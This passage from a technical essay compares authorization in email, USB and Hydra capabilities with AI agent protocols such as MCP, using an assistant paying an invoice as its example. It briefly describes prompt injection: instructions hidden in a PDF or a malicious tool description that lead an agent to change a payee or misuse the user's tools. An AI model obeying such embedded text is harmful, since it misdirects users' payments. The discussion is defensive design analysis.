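The user also has to be there to approve the new request, so browser redirects work badly if the assistant handles its invoices at three in the morning. Lodderstedt and colleagues also allow detailed requests through a backchannel, where the authorization server contacts the user separately, for example through a phone app. The bank could show the supplier's name and the 480 euros there, but the assistant would still have to wait until the user woke up and answered.

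## Email: proving who sent a message without settling whether it was wanted

Email has no equivalent of OAuth's scope field. Over more than forty years, engineers have added several ways to verify which domain sent a message, but each mailbox provider still decides for itself whether the recipient is likely to want it.

### A protocol that took the sender's word

Postel (1982), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, set out the rules (SMTP) that mail servers still follow in revised form. To deliver the 480-euro invoice, the supplier's server would connect to the user's mailbox provider and send something like this:

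```
HELO mail.supplier.example
MAIL FROM:<billing@supplier.example>
RCPT TO:<user@mailbox.example>
DATA
From: Supplier Billing <billing@supplier.example>
Subject: Invoice 2291

Please pay 480 euros.
.
```

The receiving server answers each command with a number, usually 250 for "OK". It can refuse a recipient who has no mailbox there, but the 1982 rules gave it no way to check the sender, so any machine on the network could have sent these lines. The name after `HELO` is whatever the connecting server supplies. The address after `MAIL FROM`, often called the envelope address, is mainly for returning error notices. The `From` line that the recipient sees is part of the message, and the server didn't compare it with anything.

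Postel did consider permission to read information, giving an example in which a server refuses to reveal who is on a mailing list called Executive-Washroom-List. But the standard describes no test for who may write to the people on that list.

Servers also relayed mail between people who weren't their users. Many computers in 1982 were on networks that weren't directly connected, so a message from one network to another might have to pass through a machine that was on both. Postel calls relaying an important feature of SMTP. A sender could write out the route, so that `@ONE,@TWO:JOE@THREE` meant "through ONE and TWO to Joe at THREE". A server could decline to relay a message, but the standard suggested no grounds for declining. Operators who ran an open relay, a server that passed on anyone's mail to anyone, were helping the network.

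### Closing the relays

Spammers took advantage of open relays by giving them one copy of a message to deliver to a long list of recipients. Lindberg (1999), in *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs*, calculated that a 10-kilobyte message to 10,000 customers of one internet provider took up 100 megabytes, so 40 such mailings would fill a state-of-the-art disk. Many recipients also paid for the connection time to download the message. Suing was difficult when the spammer was in the United States and the relay was in Sweden, and anyone who blocked the relay also blocked the legitimate mail it carried.

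Lindberg's rule for relays has three steps:

1. Accept the message if the recipient's domain is one that this server handles.
2. Accept it if the operator has authorized the connecting machine, which the server recognizes by its network address or, less reliably, its host name.
3. Otherwise, refuse it.

The rule ignores `HELO` and `MAIL FROM` because senders can easily forge them. It is a small piece of authorization, since it decides who may use the relay, and each operator keeps its own list. Lindberg required makers of mail software to include the ability to refuse mail, but mostly left the settings to operators. In standards, such a feature is called "mandatory to implement", meaning every conforming product must contain it, whether or not the operator switches it on.

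Lindberg wanted closed relays to force spammers into the open, where providers could block them and courts could reach them. Lindberg didn't expect this to end spam. Even if 99% of servers had followed the rule from the first day, spammers could have found the other 1% or connected directly to each recipient's server. Lindberg thought the ultimate solution might be social, political or legal.

A list of trusted network addresses works badly for an employee who sends mail from a hotel. Authenticated submission solves this by having the employee's mail program log in to the company's mail server, which then passes the message on. Hutzler, who described this practice for the IETF, expected it to clarify who was accountable for a message but not to solve spam by itself. The company can now tell which employee sent a message, but the recipient's provider can't, because it sees only a connection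 from the company's server.

### Three checks on the sender

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) deals with that second connection. According to an IETF draft of the standard, existing protocols placed no restriction on the address a host could put after `MAIL FROM`. With SPF, a domain's owner lists the machines that may use the domain in `MAIL FROM` and publishes the list in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of names, where any receiving server can look it up. But SPF covers only this envelope address, so a forger can still put a different one in the `From` line.

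With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the signer adds a digital signature covering the message body and selected headers, using a private key, and publishes the matching public key in the DNS. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) describes the signer as taking some responsibility for the message. The signer may not be the author, since a newsletter service or a mailing list can sign too.

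DKIM's designers deliberately left the question of trust to other software. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Service Overview* (Hansen, Crocker and Hallam-Baker, 2009) states that a valid signature by itself "neither lowers nor raises" the trust a receiver should place in a message. The signature supplies a reliable name, which the receiver's filters can look up in their records of past behavior. The designers also wanted people to remain able to send mail without identifying themselves, which is possible because the signature identifies a domain and not a person.

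The third check, DMARC, connects the first two to the address the recipient sees. In the version specified in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the `From` line. The domain's owner chooses whether the match must be exact or can be another domain of the same organization. The owner also publishes a preference for how receivers should handle failures (`none`, `quarantine` or `reject`), but receivers don't have to follow it.

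DMARC joined the IETF's standards track only on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), after about seven years of work on the revision.

### The invoice and a convincing fake

Suppose the supplier has published these three DNS records:

```
supplier.example                 "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all"
k1._domainkey.supplier.example   "v=DKIM1; p=(public key)"
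_dmarc.supplier.example          "v=DMARC1; p=reject"
```

When the invoice arrives, the user's mailbox provider makes three checks:

1. **SPF:** The connection comes from 192.0.2.10, and the envelope address is at `supplier.example`. The first record lists that machine, so SPF passes. The `-all` means that no other machine may use the domain.
2. **DKIM:** The signature names `supplier.example` and the key `k1`. The provider fetches the key from the second record and confirms that the signed parts of the message haven't changed, so DKIM passes.
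3. **DMARC:** The `From` line also contains `supplier.example`. It matches the domain in both earlier checks, so DMARC passes. Had neither check produced a match, the third record would have asked the provider to reject the message.

Now a spammer registers `supplier-billing.example`, publishes the same three kinds of record for it, and sends the user a fake invoice with different bank details. SPF passes because the spammer listed the sending machine, DKIM because the spammer signed the message, and DMARC because all the domains match. All three checks worked correctly, since the message did come from `supplier-billing.example`.

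The results for some other messages are less intuitive:

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's invoice, sent directly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A fake from the spammer's own domain | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A fake with `supplier.example` in the `From` line and the spammer's domain everywhere else | Pass, for the spammer's domain | Pass, for the spammer's domain | Fail |
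| The real invoice, forwarded unchanged with its original envelope address | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The real invoice, sent through a mailing list that uses its own envelope address and adds a footer | Pass, for the list's domain | Fail | Fail |

DMARC stops the fake message in the third row, which SPF and DKIM would have let through, but it also fails the genuine message in the last row. Herr and Levine exclude lookalike domains and misleading display names, such as "Supplier Billing", from DMARC's scope. They add that a pass doesn't guarantee a message is safe or desirable to deliver.

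Because the spammer uses a real domain, filters can associate complaints with `supplier-billing.example` and block it once enough recipients complain. But the spammer can register another domain next week, and the new one will have no history.

These standards do settle one authorization question, which is who may send mail under a domain's name. That question is easy to standardize because a domain has a clear owner and sending mail is the same action everywhere. Whether a user wants an invoice from a particular sender depends on what the user has bought, and the mailbox provider has no list of the user's purchases.

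### How the MARID group fell apart

Even the narrow question about domain names took years to settle. In 2004, the IETF set up a working group called MARID to agree on one way for domains to list their authorized mail servers, with a draft standard due that August. SPF checked the envelope address, while Microsoft's alternative, Sender ID, searched the message's headers for the address most likely responsible for sending it.

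Microsoft had also applied for patents. In a statement to the IETF, *Updated Microsoft's Statement about IPR* (Sandbo, 2004), it acknowledged that anyone who implemented the two Sender ID drafts together would probably infringe those patents. The company offered a free license but wanted to stop developers from licensing the technology to others, according to CBS News' *Patent Spat Kills Anti-Spam Plan*. Open-source projects depend on passing such rights to their users. On 2 September, the Apache Software Foundation said in an open letter, *ASF Position Regarding Sender ID* (2004), that the license terms were a barrier for its projects, which included the spam filter SpamAssassin.

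The group then failed within three weeks. Its co-chairs found no consensus on deploying Sender ID and suggested separating Microsoft's procedure from the rest of the specification (InternetNews, *MARID Floats Sender ID Compromise*). *Microsoft Stretches E-Mail Authentication Patent Claims* (Seltzer, 2004) reports that participants read Microsoft's newly published patent application in mid-September and thought it also covered the older SPF. AOL, Sender ID's biggest supporter outside Microsoft, withdrew its backing (InternetNews, *IETF Shutters E-Mail Working Group*). On 22 September, the IETF announced that it would close the group.

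Hardie's closing message, *IETF MARID Working Group to Close* (2004), puts more weight on engineering than the press did. Participants had disagreed from the start about what a domain should publish and how a receiver should check it, and the available data didn't clearly favor either design. The patents made it harder to judge the trade-offs on technical grounds. CBS News reports that old technical objections resurfaced once members began looking for a compromise on the patents. So the patents made the split much harder to repair, but they probably didn't cause it.

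In April 2006, the IETF published both designs, SPF and Sender ID, as experiments and asked the community to observe them for two years, but the process took six. *Resolution of the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and Sender ID Experiments* (Kucherawy, 2012) reported that 39.6% of the million most popular web domains had published SPF records and that fewer than 1% had published records in Sender ID's format. In one sample of about 150,000 messages, the two methods reached the same verdict more than 95% of the time. Hotmail reported about 80% agreement across billions of messages. After engineers had spent eight years on the choice, none of the data showed that either method was substantially more accurate.

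Kucherawy also describes a mistake in the SPF experiment. Domains could publish their list in either of two types of DNS record and had to use at least one. If a domain used one type and a receiver looked only for the other, both would comply with the standard while "failing utterly to interoperate". The mistake did little damage because almost everyone used the same type, but it shows that a mandatory requirement doesn't ensure interoperability if each side can satisfy it in a different way.

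### The large mailbox providers set the terms

Publishing SPF, DKIM and DMARC records was voluntary until companies with hundreds of millions of mailboxes required it for delivery. Google announced its rules in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* in October 2023, and they took effect in February 2024. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, according to AWS's *An Overview of Bulk Sender Changes at Yahoo/Gmail*.

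Google's rules apply to anyone who sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts all messages from the same primary domain together, so a shop that sends 2,500 from its main domain and 2,500 from a promotional subdomain is a bulk sender. Bulk senders must authenticate their mail. They must also let recipients unsubscribe from commercial mail with one click, process those requests within two days, and keep their spam rate below a set limit. *Gmail's enforcement ramps up* (Lilley, 2025) gives that limit as 0.3%.

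Microsoft followed with rules for Outlook.com, its consumer service. Puneeth (2025) announced them in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* on 2 April 2025, and they took effect on 5 May. Microsoft's pages differ on the penalty. *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* describes sending failing messages to the junk folder first and possibly rejecting them later, while *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains a rejection. Gmail stepped up temporary and permanent rejections in November 2025, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

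Microsoft requires both SPF and DKIM to pass, which is stricter than DMARC's own test, but it accepts a DMARC preference of `none`. A company can therefore satisfy Microsoft while asking receivers to take no action against people who forge its name. Microsoft told a commenter that it hoped to tighten this over time without causing major disruption.

The unsubscribe and spam-rate rules go beyond identity and come closer to addressing whether a message was wanted. One-click unsubscribing now gives recipients a common way to revoke permission for bulk email, although there was never a common way to grant it. The spam rate is a cruder measure. If it is the share of delivered messages that recipients complain about, a sender of 5,000 messages a day reaches the ceiling at 15 complaints. Complaints come only after the messages arrive, and the penalty affects all the sender's mail, including messages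 that other people wanted.

Mandates do seem to change senders' behavior. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that an earlier Gmail rule, which required only some form of authentication, reduced unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 75%. That figure predates the bulk-sender rules, so it can't measure their effect. It also doesn't show that spam fell by 75%, because spammers can authenticate their mail too.

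Email services still rely mainly on filters to stop spam. Google said in the 2023 announcement that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If both figures cover the same mail, up to about 15 million such messages still reached inboxes every day.

The IETF could not have imposed these rules. Under Herr and Levine's standard, domains don't have to publish preferences, and receivers can ignore those that are published. The law firm article *New Gmail Marketing Requirements Will Impact Most Advertisers* points out that Google's rules aren't legal requirements either, but a business that wants to reach Gmail's more than 1.8 billion users has little choice but to follow them. A few dominant agent platforms could perhaps put similar pressure on the companies that connect to them.

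### The cost to forwarders and small senders

A plumber who emails a few dozen customers a day is well below the 5,000-message threshold. A small business above it usually has little technical work to do if it sends all its mail through one provider, which can sign the messages and supply the DNS records. The harder cases involve forwarded mail.

Suppose a ticket seller emails someone whose old address forwards to Outlook.com. The seller's SPF record lists the seller's machines but not the forwarding server, so the forwarded message can fail SPF even if nobody has altered it. DMARC would still accept the message because of its DKIM signature, but Microsoft's rule, read literally, would not accept it without an SPF pass.

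A commenter on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* seems to have run into this problem. The commenter bought event tickets using a forwarded address that had worked for well over 20 years, and received the first two emails but never the one needed to verify the account. In another comment, a business reported that Outlook.com had blocked some of its mail even though all three checks passed. A third commenter wrote that a growing number of companies were complaining to their email services, which were struggling to reach the right people at Microsoft. These individual complaints don't show how often such failures occur, but the mechanism behind the first is well known. PowerDMARC's *DMARC RFC 9989, 9990, and 9991 Replace RFC 7489* notes that the new standard acknowledges the problem and advises against a strict `reject` preference where mailing lists are common.

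A partial repair called ARC lets a forwarder record which checks a message passed before forwarding. Under Google's *Email sender guidelines*, Gmail treats a message as unauthenticated if the record shows an earlier failure. If the record shows a pass, Gmail still runs its own check rather than accepting the message as authenticated. This caution is reasonable because a spammer can run a forwarding server and write favorable records, but it means an honest forwarder can't vouch for a message.

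Microsoft told a commenter that it had not yet extended the rules to business customers because their complex mail flows can break DMARC. A family with its own domain and a forwarding rule can have the same problem but gets no exemption. For bulk mail, the rules are probably worth the burden they impose, since the requirements are easy to meet for anyone who sends thousands of messages a day. But part of that burden falls on third parties, such as people who run forwarding services and mailing lists, who had no say in the rules and can lose mail without having done anything wrong.

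### How an unwanted email differs from an unwanted payment

Deciding whether the supplier may write to the user closely resembles authorization, since it involves a party, an action and a resource (the user's mailbox). But email and banking have opposite defaults. Crocker and colleagues wanted to preserve anyone's ability to write to anyone else without an introduction, whereas a bank refuses every payment order until it has a reason to accept one.

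Mistakes in filtering email also do less harm. An unwanted email doesn't itself move money or delete files, and the user can ignore it. If a filter wrongly puts a good message in the junk folder, the user can often retrieve it. Email providers can therefore rely on filters that make occasional mistakes. A bank whose filter stopped 99.9% of a million fraudulent payment orders would still carry out a thousand of them.

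Reputation is also a poor guide to a single action. A complaint rate of 0.3% is useful for judging a company that sends thousands of newsletters, but it is very little help in deciding whether an agent should pay a particular invoice to a particular account.

The difference shrinks when an agent reads the mail. The fake invoice from `supplier-billing.example` passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and if the office assistant accepts its bank details, the email has in effect started a payment. The sender checks are already finished, so whether the payment goes through depends on whether the assistant's token lets it pay an account the user has never approved.

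## USB: devices that declare their own role

Anthropic's documentation compares MCP to "a USB-C port for AI applications", because each replaces many kinds of connection with one standard. The two also handle permission similarly. A USB device reports its type, and for most of USB's history computers have acted on that report without checking it.

USB-C is only a connector. The USB standard sets the rules for what happens after someone plugs in a device. A group of computer companies introduced USB in 1996 to replace several incompatible ports.

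### From the plug to the driver

Suppose the supplier hands over the 480-euro invoice on a USB stick. The user's computer, called the host, has to find out what the stick is before it can open any files. Tian, Scaife and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2018 survey of USB attacks and defenses, describe this procedure, which is called enumeration:

1. The host notices a voltage change on the data pins, which shows that there is a new device and how fast it can communicate.
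2. The host requests the device's descriptor, a short record with the manufacturer's number, the product's number and usually a serial number.
3. The host resets the device and gives it an address.
4. The host requests a list of the device's interfaces. Each interface is one function and has a class number, such as 08 for storage or 03 for keyboards and mice.
5. The operating system loads a driver for each interface, and the stick is ready to use.

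The USB Implementers Forum (USB-IF), the industry body behind the standard, assigns the class numbers, so 08, unlike an OAuth scope, means the same thing on every computer. But the device supplies the number, and none of these five steps checks whether it is appropriate.

One device can have several interfaces. Tian and colleagues give the example of a headset with a microphone, two speakers and a keyboard, which it needs for its volume buttons. A host can't treat an unexpected keyboard as proof of fraud, because many honest products contain one. The supplier's stick could use the same feature:

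```
Interface 0   class 08   storage
Interface 1   class 03   keyboard
```

The host would load both drivers. The user would see a folder containing the invoice, while the hidden keyboard typed into whatever window was open. If the user had logged in to the bank, the keyboard could fill in a payment. The operating system would handle its keystrokes the same way as the user's.

The word "security" doesn't appear in the first USB specification. Tian and colleagues connect USB's default trust in devices to the promise that made it popular, that a device should work as soon as someone plugs it in. Asking the user to approve devices first can also be impractical. If a desktop computer's only keyboard and mouse use USB, the user may have no way to answer.

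### BadUSB and the dropped drives

In August 2014, Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell of Security Research Labs (SRLabs) showed that an attacker could turn an ordinary USB stick into such a device without adding any hardware. According to the abstract of their talk, *BadUSB* (Black Hat, 2014), they took complete control of a computer and demonstrated a self-replicating virus that existing defenses could not detect.

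Every USB stick has a controller chip that runs its own software, called firmware. SRLabs' *USB peripherals can turn against their users* (2014) explains that very common chips had no protection against reprogramming. With new firmware, a stick could act as a keyboard, or as a network card that redirected the computer's traffic. Virus scanners didn't help because they check the files on a stick and can't read its firmware. A device can also change roles while in use. SC Magazine's *Black Hat 2014* (2014) quotes Nohl saying that it can "deregister and register again as a different device". To the computer, this looks the same as the user unplugging one device and plugging in another.

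The attack follows the USB rules. *FirmUSB* (2017), a paper on inspecting firmware for hidden functions, attributes the problem to the fact that USB has no way to limit what a device does or to determine which functions it can declare.

USB-IF responded in 2014 that an attacker would need physical access to a device to corrupt it. It said manufacturers could decide whether to build in protection, and consumers should make sure their devices came from a trusted source. Tian and colleagues object that consumers cannot establish where a device came from.

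For *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues left 297 drives around the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in April 2015. They left them at 30 locations and two times of day, and used five kinds of drive: unlabeled, attached to keys, marked with a return address, labeled "confidential", and labeled "final exam solutions". The files were web pages that loaded an image from the researchers' server, so they could see when someone opened one on a computer with an internet connection. The pages ran no code and offered the finder a paid survey.

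People took 290 of the drives (98%) and opened files on 135 (45%). Someone opened the first file within six minutes of a drop, and the median delay was 6.9 hours. Labels that appealed to greed or curiosity made no significant difference. Finders opened files on 29% of the drives with a return address, compared with 45% of the unlabeled ones, but with about 60 drives of each kind, the gap could be due to chance.

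In the survey, 68% of respondents said they had connected the drive to find its owner, and 68% said they had taken no precautions. Of those who took precautions, ten had scanned the drive with antivirus software, which would not have found altered firmware, and five had relied on their operating system or security software.

The experiment took place on one campus more than a decade ago, and the 98% includes drives that people may never have plugged in. The 45% is a better guide. For a BadUSB attack it is a minimum, because a hidden keyboard works once the drive is plugged in, even if nobody opens a file. The experiment also weakens USB-IF's argument about physical access, because an attacker only needs to handle their own drive and leave it where a helpful person will find it.

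### A certificate for the manufacturer

In 2016, USB-IF and the companies that develop the standard introduced USB Type-C Authentication, which lets a host check a device's certificate before using it. Contributors to the specification included Apple, Google, Intel and Microsoft.

The manufacturer gives each device a private key and a certificate. By default, USB-IF vouches for the manufacturer, which vouches for the device. The host reads this chain of certificates, then sends the device a random number. The device signs the number with its private key, which shows that it holds the matching key and hasn't merely copied the certificate from another product.

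The certificate identifies the manufacturer, the product and the individual device. IEC's *Universal serial bus interfaces for data and power* (2018), the international edition of the specification, adds fields for power supply, cable capabilities and security ratings. No standard field shows whether the product is a drive or a keyboard.

That selection makes sense for chargers. Badly made USB-C cables had already damaged computers, and Tian and colleagues suggest that the designers started with this problem and later extended the protocol to other products. A manufacturer can test and certify how much current its charger can safely supply, and that limit is the same for every host.

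For other devices, the designers seem to have tried to authenticate function by including a hash (a short fingerprint) of all the device's descriptors in its signed reply. But the firmware supplies those descriptors, so if someone reprograms the supplier's stick to add a keyboard, the new firmware can pass the altered list to the stick's signing chip. The certificate is genuine and the signature is valid, so the host learns that a reputable company made the stick, but not that the company never intended it to act as a keyboard.

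Tian and colleagues also tested a model of the protocol with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks. A successful check guaranteed the device's identity and original functions only if they assumed that the firmware was trustworthy, for instance because the chip accepted only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Their model assumed that the host accepts every certificate chain, so an attack in which the device supplies its own chain and key might fail against a host that checks chains properly. The objection about the signing chip doesn't depend on that assumption.

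Even if a certificate listed a device's functions, the host would still have to decide which ones to allow. Under the specification, an organization can set a policy on acceptable products, but Tian and colleagues found no policy language, file format or method of installation. The USB 3.0 Promoter Group presented this as an advantage in its announcement, saying that products "retain control over the security policies to be implemented and enforced". A bank branch and a photo shop need different rules about customers' USB sticks, but they could still have written those rules in a common format.

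The protocol has no way to revoke a certificate, and hosts ignore the expiry date. If an attacker extracted the key from one cheap USB stick, hosts would keep accepting the key.

Few products seem to use USB authentication. In 2018, Tian and colleagues knew of two commercial ones, a software package and a controller chip for chargers. USB-IF launched a certification program in January 2019, with DigiCert managing the certificates, but still described the protocol as optional (USB-IF, 2019). The edition in its document library, *USB Authentication Specification Rev. 1.0 with ECN and Errata* (2019), includes corrections only up to that month. There appear to be no public adoption figures since then. A host that required certificates would have to reject nearly every older device, which Tian and colleagues expected very few organizations to do.

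### Permission in the operating system

Linux had a simpler control well before BadUSB. *Authorizing (or not) your USB devices to connect to the system* (Perez-Gonzalez, 2007) describes a switch that keeps a new device unusable until the administrator authorizes it. Linux now has a similar switch for each interface, so an administrator can accept a headset's speakers and refuse its keyboard. Both switches allow everything by default.

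The switch needs a policy to operate it, and USBGuard is a program that supplies one. It compares each new device with a list of rules and, as Red Hat's *Using USBGuard* explains, enforces the result through the Linux switch. USBGuard's *Rule Language* gives this example of a complete policy:

```
allow with-interface equals { 08:*:* }
```

One of USBGuard's example policies accepts a device whose only interface is storage and blocks anything else until the user decides. Another accepts a keyboard only if no other USB keyboard is already in use, which would stop a USB stick from adding a second one.

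A research prototype called GoodUSB, which Tian and colleagues describe, puts the question to the user. It shows what the device claims to be and loads only the drivers that fit what the user expects. The results for several devices would be:

| Device | Linux default | USBGuard with the rule above | GoodUSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stick | Works | Works | Works |
| Stick with a hidden keyboard | Both functions work | Blocked | Storage only |
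| Stick that declares only a keyboard | Works as a keyboard | Blocked | Blocked, if the user expects storage |
| Ordinary keyboard | Works | Blocked | Works |
| Stick with a fraudulent invoice on it | Works | Works | Works |

All these rules rely on what the device declares. Perez-Gonzalez warns that anyone with the right equipment can fake a descriptor, and calls checking the class the worst possible verification. That is correct if the aim is to recognize a particular device, such as the one USB stick a shop's kiosk should accept. A false declaration helps an attacker much less if the aim is to limit what a device can do. For example, a keyboard that declares itself as storage gets a storage driver, which doesn't accept keystrokes.

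Since macOS 13, Mac laptops with Apple's own processors have by default asked the user to approve a new accessory before it can exchange data, according to release notes reposted by AskWoody. Power adapters and standalone displays are exempt, and a refused accessory can still charge. The user can answer the prompt with the laptop's built-in keyboard. To use the laptop with the lid closed, the user must first approve an external display, keyboard and mouse, according to Apple's *Allow USB and other accessories to connect to your Mac*.

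Phones are more permissive. Apple's *Allow USB and other accessories to connect to your iPhone or iPad* states that an unlocked device accepts any accessory by default. Users of models with a USB-C port can approve each accessory instead. On Android, a newer protection blocks new data connections while the screen is locked, though Google's *Protect your Android device from USB threats with Advanced Protection Mode* notes that existing connections stay active. Android Authority reports that this protection applies only to people who turn on Advanced Protection, an optional set of stricter security features.

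Even this limited restriction may slow charging while a phone is locked, because many fast chargers have to exchange data with the phone, as Android Authority's *This new Android security feature could interfere with fast charging* (2025) explains. The benefit for most people is uncertain. TidBITS's *Juice Jacking Protection Setting Broken in iOS 26* says there are no reports of real attacks through public charging stations, the danger people often associate with such settings. A permissive default on phones may therefore be reasonable.

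Apple's settings apply to an accessory as a whole. Someone who finds a drive and wants to return it will probably choose "Allow", because they can't look for the owner's name otherwise. With GoodUSB, the same person could read the files without also letting the drive act as a keyboard.

### Where the comparison with MCP breaks down

An MCP tool's description, like a USB device's class, comes from its supplier, and a certificate identifying the supplier would not make the description true. But a USB host has more control than an MCP client because it controls the driver. If a USB stick declares only storage, the host can restrict it to that role even if the declaration is false. A remote MCP server runs its tools on its own computers, where the client has no such control. If a tool described as "look up invoice" also pays the invoice, the client can refuse to call it or withhold a token that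 permits payments, but it can't make the tool match its description. A local server is closer to the USB case, since the user's operating system can deny it access to files or the network regardless of how its tools are described.

USB-IF could also define its classes in advance because devices do a fairly small number of things. Tools have no such list. A class can also be broad even when everyone agrees on its meaning. Permission to act as a keyboard covers every key, so a certified keyboard that the user has approved can still type a payment of 4,800 euros. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that GoodUSB can't prevent this.

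A USB class is a number that selects a driver, whereas a language model reads a tool's description as text. A malicious description might therefore influence what the agent does with the user's other tools. USB descriptors can also do harm by exploiting programming errors, and in 2017 an automated test found more than 40 bugs in Linux's USB drivers. Developers can fix such errors one by one, but they have no comparable repair for malicious tool descriptions.

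MCP gives servers more protection from hosts than USB gives devices. A remote MCP server can require a token before it releases anything. USB Type-C Authentication lets a host authenticate a USB stick but gives the stick no way to authenticate the host, so any computer that accepts the stick can read its files unless the manufacturer has added encryption or a password.

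## Why standards bodies leave permissions out

The groups behind HTTP, OAuth, email and USB worked on different problems in different decades, but each left most decisions about permission to someone else. There are good reasons to let each service define what its own actions mean and who may perform them. Those reasons don't apply to the parts of a permission that work the same way everywhere, such as when it ends and whether its holder can pass on more than the holder received. Commercial incentives and the way standards groups divide their work are a better explanation for leaving those parts out than any design principle.

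### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that a network should not try to provide a function that only the programs at its two ends can carry out completely. Its main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The disk may misread the file, a program may make a mistake while copying it, either computer may crash, and the network may lose or alter data. A perfectly reliable network prevents only the last of these problems. The file transfer program therefore has to compute a checksum (a short number derived from the file's contents) for the stored copy, compare it with the original's, and copy the file again if they differ. Once it does this, a more reliable network saves some retries but doesn't make the result any more correct.

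Payments raise a similar problem. Suppose the bank receives two orders to pay the supplier 480 euros. The assistant may have repeated one order after a timeout, or the user may owe money on two invoices. Saltzer and colleagues point out that a network can discard duplicates it created itself, but when an application repeats a request, the repeat reaches the network as a new message. MCP and A2A are in the same position as the network, because the bank has the record of past payments and the user knows what is owed, but the protocol between them has neither piece of information.

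This is a good argument against having an agent protocol decide whether to allow a payment, but a weaker one against a standard way to carry the permission. The checksum is useful because the network delivers it from one end to the other without interpreting it. A permission that names the supplier and the 480 euros could travel the same way, with the user approving it at one end and the bank checking it at the other.

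An incident at MIT shows what can happen without such a check. Several local networks exchanged data through gateway computers, and the system checked each transmission between gateways for errors. Programmers assumed these checks kept their files safe, but one gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data internally, where no check applied. This corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand. A chain of agents with a valid token on every connection has a similar weakness, because the supplier's account number can change inside an agent when its language model misreads the PDF or follows instructions hidden in it.

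Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, and warn that designers must identify the ends carefully. On a live phone call, the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word, so the network should deliver sound quickly even if some of it is damaged. Someone listening to a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy matters more. Likewise, a user who watches the assistant pay the invoice can catch a wrong amount. If the assistant works overnight, the user has to state the decision in advance in a form the bank can check.

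### Rights that the kernel did not understand

Operating system designers have a related principle of separating policy (the decision about who may do what) from mechanism (the machinery that carries out the decision). This principle guided Hydra, an experimental operating system at Carnegie Mellon University. In a 1975 paper, Levin and colleagues described Hydra's kernel, the core program that controls the machine, as consisting almost entirely of mechanisms. Software outside the kernel set the policies.

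This might sound like a defense of MCP, which carries scopes and leaves their meaning to each server. But Hydra's kernel did much more with permissions than MCP does. As Cohen and Jefferson, in *Protection in the Hydra Operating System*, explain, a program could reach a file or any other object only through a capability, an unforgeable reference with a list of 24 rights that were each present or absent. The kernel defined the 16 general rights. The other eight meant whatever the software behind that type of object wanted them to mean. A program that passed a capability to another program could apply a mask to remove some of the rights. For a bank account, the result might look like this:

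```
                      read      pay saved   pay new   close
                      balance   supplier    payee     account
Assistant holds          1          1          1         0
Mask                     0          1          0         1
Next agent receives      0          1          0         0
```

The next agent receives only the rights that have a 1 in both rows. The mask includes closing the account, but the assistant never had that right and can't pass it on. The kernel can compare the rows without interpreting the columns. It relies only on the rule that adding a right never reduces what a program can do. Attenuation within one system therefore doesn't require a shared vocabulary.

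These rights can't express a limit of 480 euros. A numeric limit could work in much the same way if a standard specified that a lower number always means less authority, but Rich Authorization Requests has no such rule.

Hydra also had one mechanism for revoking access and another for guaranteeing that nobody would revoke it, and it let other software choose between them. Separating policy from mechanism is therefore a reason to leave a list of permissions out of a protocol, but it is also a reason to include attenuation and revocation, which are mechanisms.

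Hydra's problem was easier in one respect, because a single kernel managed every capability on the machine. Agents at different companies could use its method if all the permissions came from the same bank, but it would not help if a payments company accepted the user's permission and then used a separate one of its own. Hydra also made an exception to attenuation by letting a trusted procedure gain rights that its caller lacked. For example, a procedure might need to open a directory's internal records to find one file for a user who couldn't read those records directly. An accounting firm's agent may similarly need to consult the firm's ledger for a customer who can't see it, which a strict rule that authority never grows would forbid.

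### Who should decide

David Clark, who co-wrote the end-to-end paper, later helped extend its reasoning to conflicts of interest. In *Tussle in Cyberspace*, Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues (2002) describe an internet on which users, companies and governments keep adapting the technology to get their way. They advise engineers to let the outcome vary from place to place, because people will break a design that dictates it, and to keep disputed functions separate from the rest. Domain names are their example of a failure to separate functions. The same names identify computers and express trademarks, so trademark disputes have entangled the whole naming system.

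Payment limits could easily cause this kind of dispute. A user might let an agent pay any amount under 5,000 euros, while the user's employer wants a limit of 500 and the bank wants to review every first payment to a new account. If MCP fixed one limit, some of these parties would work around it. That is a good reason for a standard to leave the limit open and keep authorization in a separate part of the specification, as MCP does.

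But Clark and colleagues also want protocols to let every party express a choice, and a scope such as `payments:write` only lets the user say yes or no. They also reject the idea that a design can be neutral, and letting each service define its own scopes gives that service power over what users can choose. They acknowledge that choice can burden inexperienced users and suggest that other companies might offer ready-made settings. Those companies would struggle to offer a setting such as "no payments over 500 euros" if every bank described payments differently.

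A more direct defense of the omission is that only the owner of a resource knows what an action on it means. The bank knows whether it can reverse a payment and whether its fee is added to the 480 euros. Rosenberg and Jennings (2026) similarly argue in *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, a draft submitted to the IETF, that only the owner of an API (the interface through which programs use a service) can decide which of its operations need the user's confirmation.

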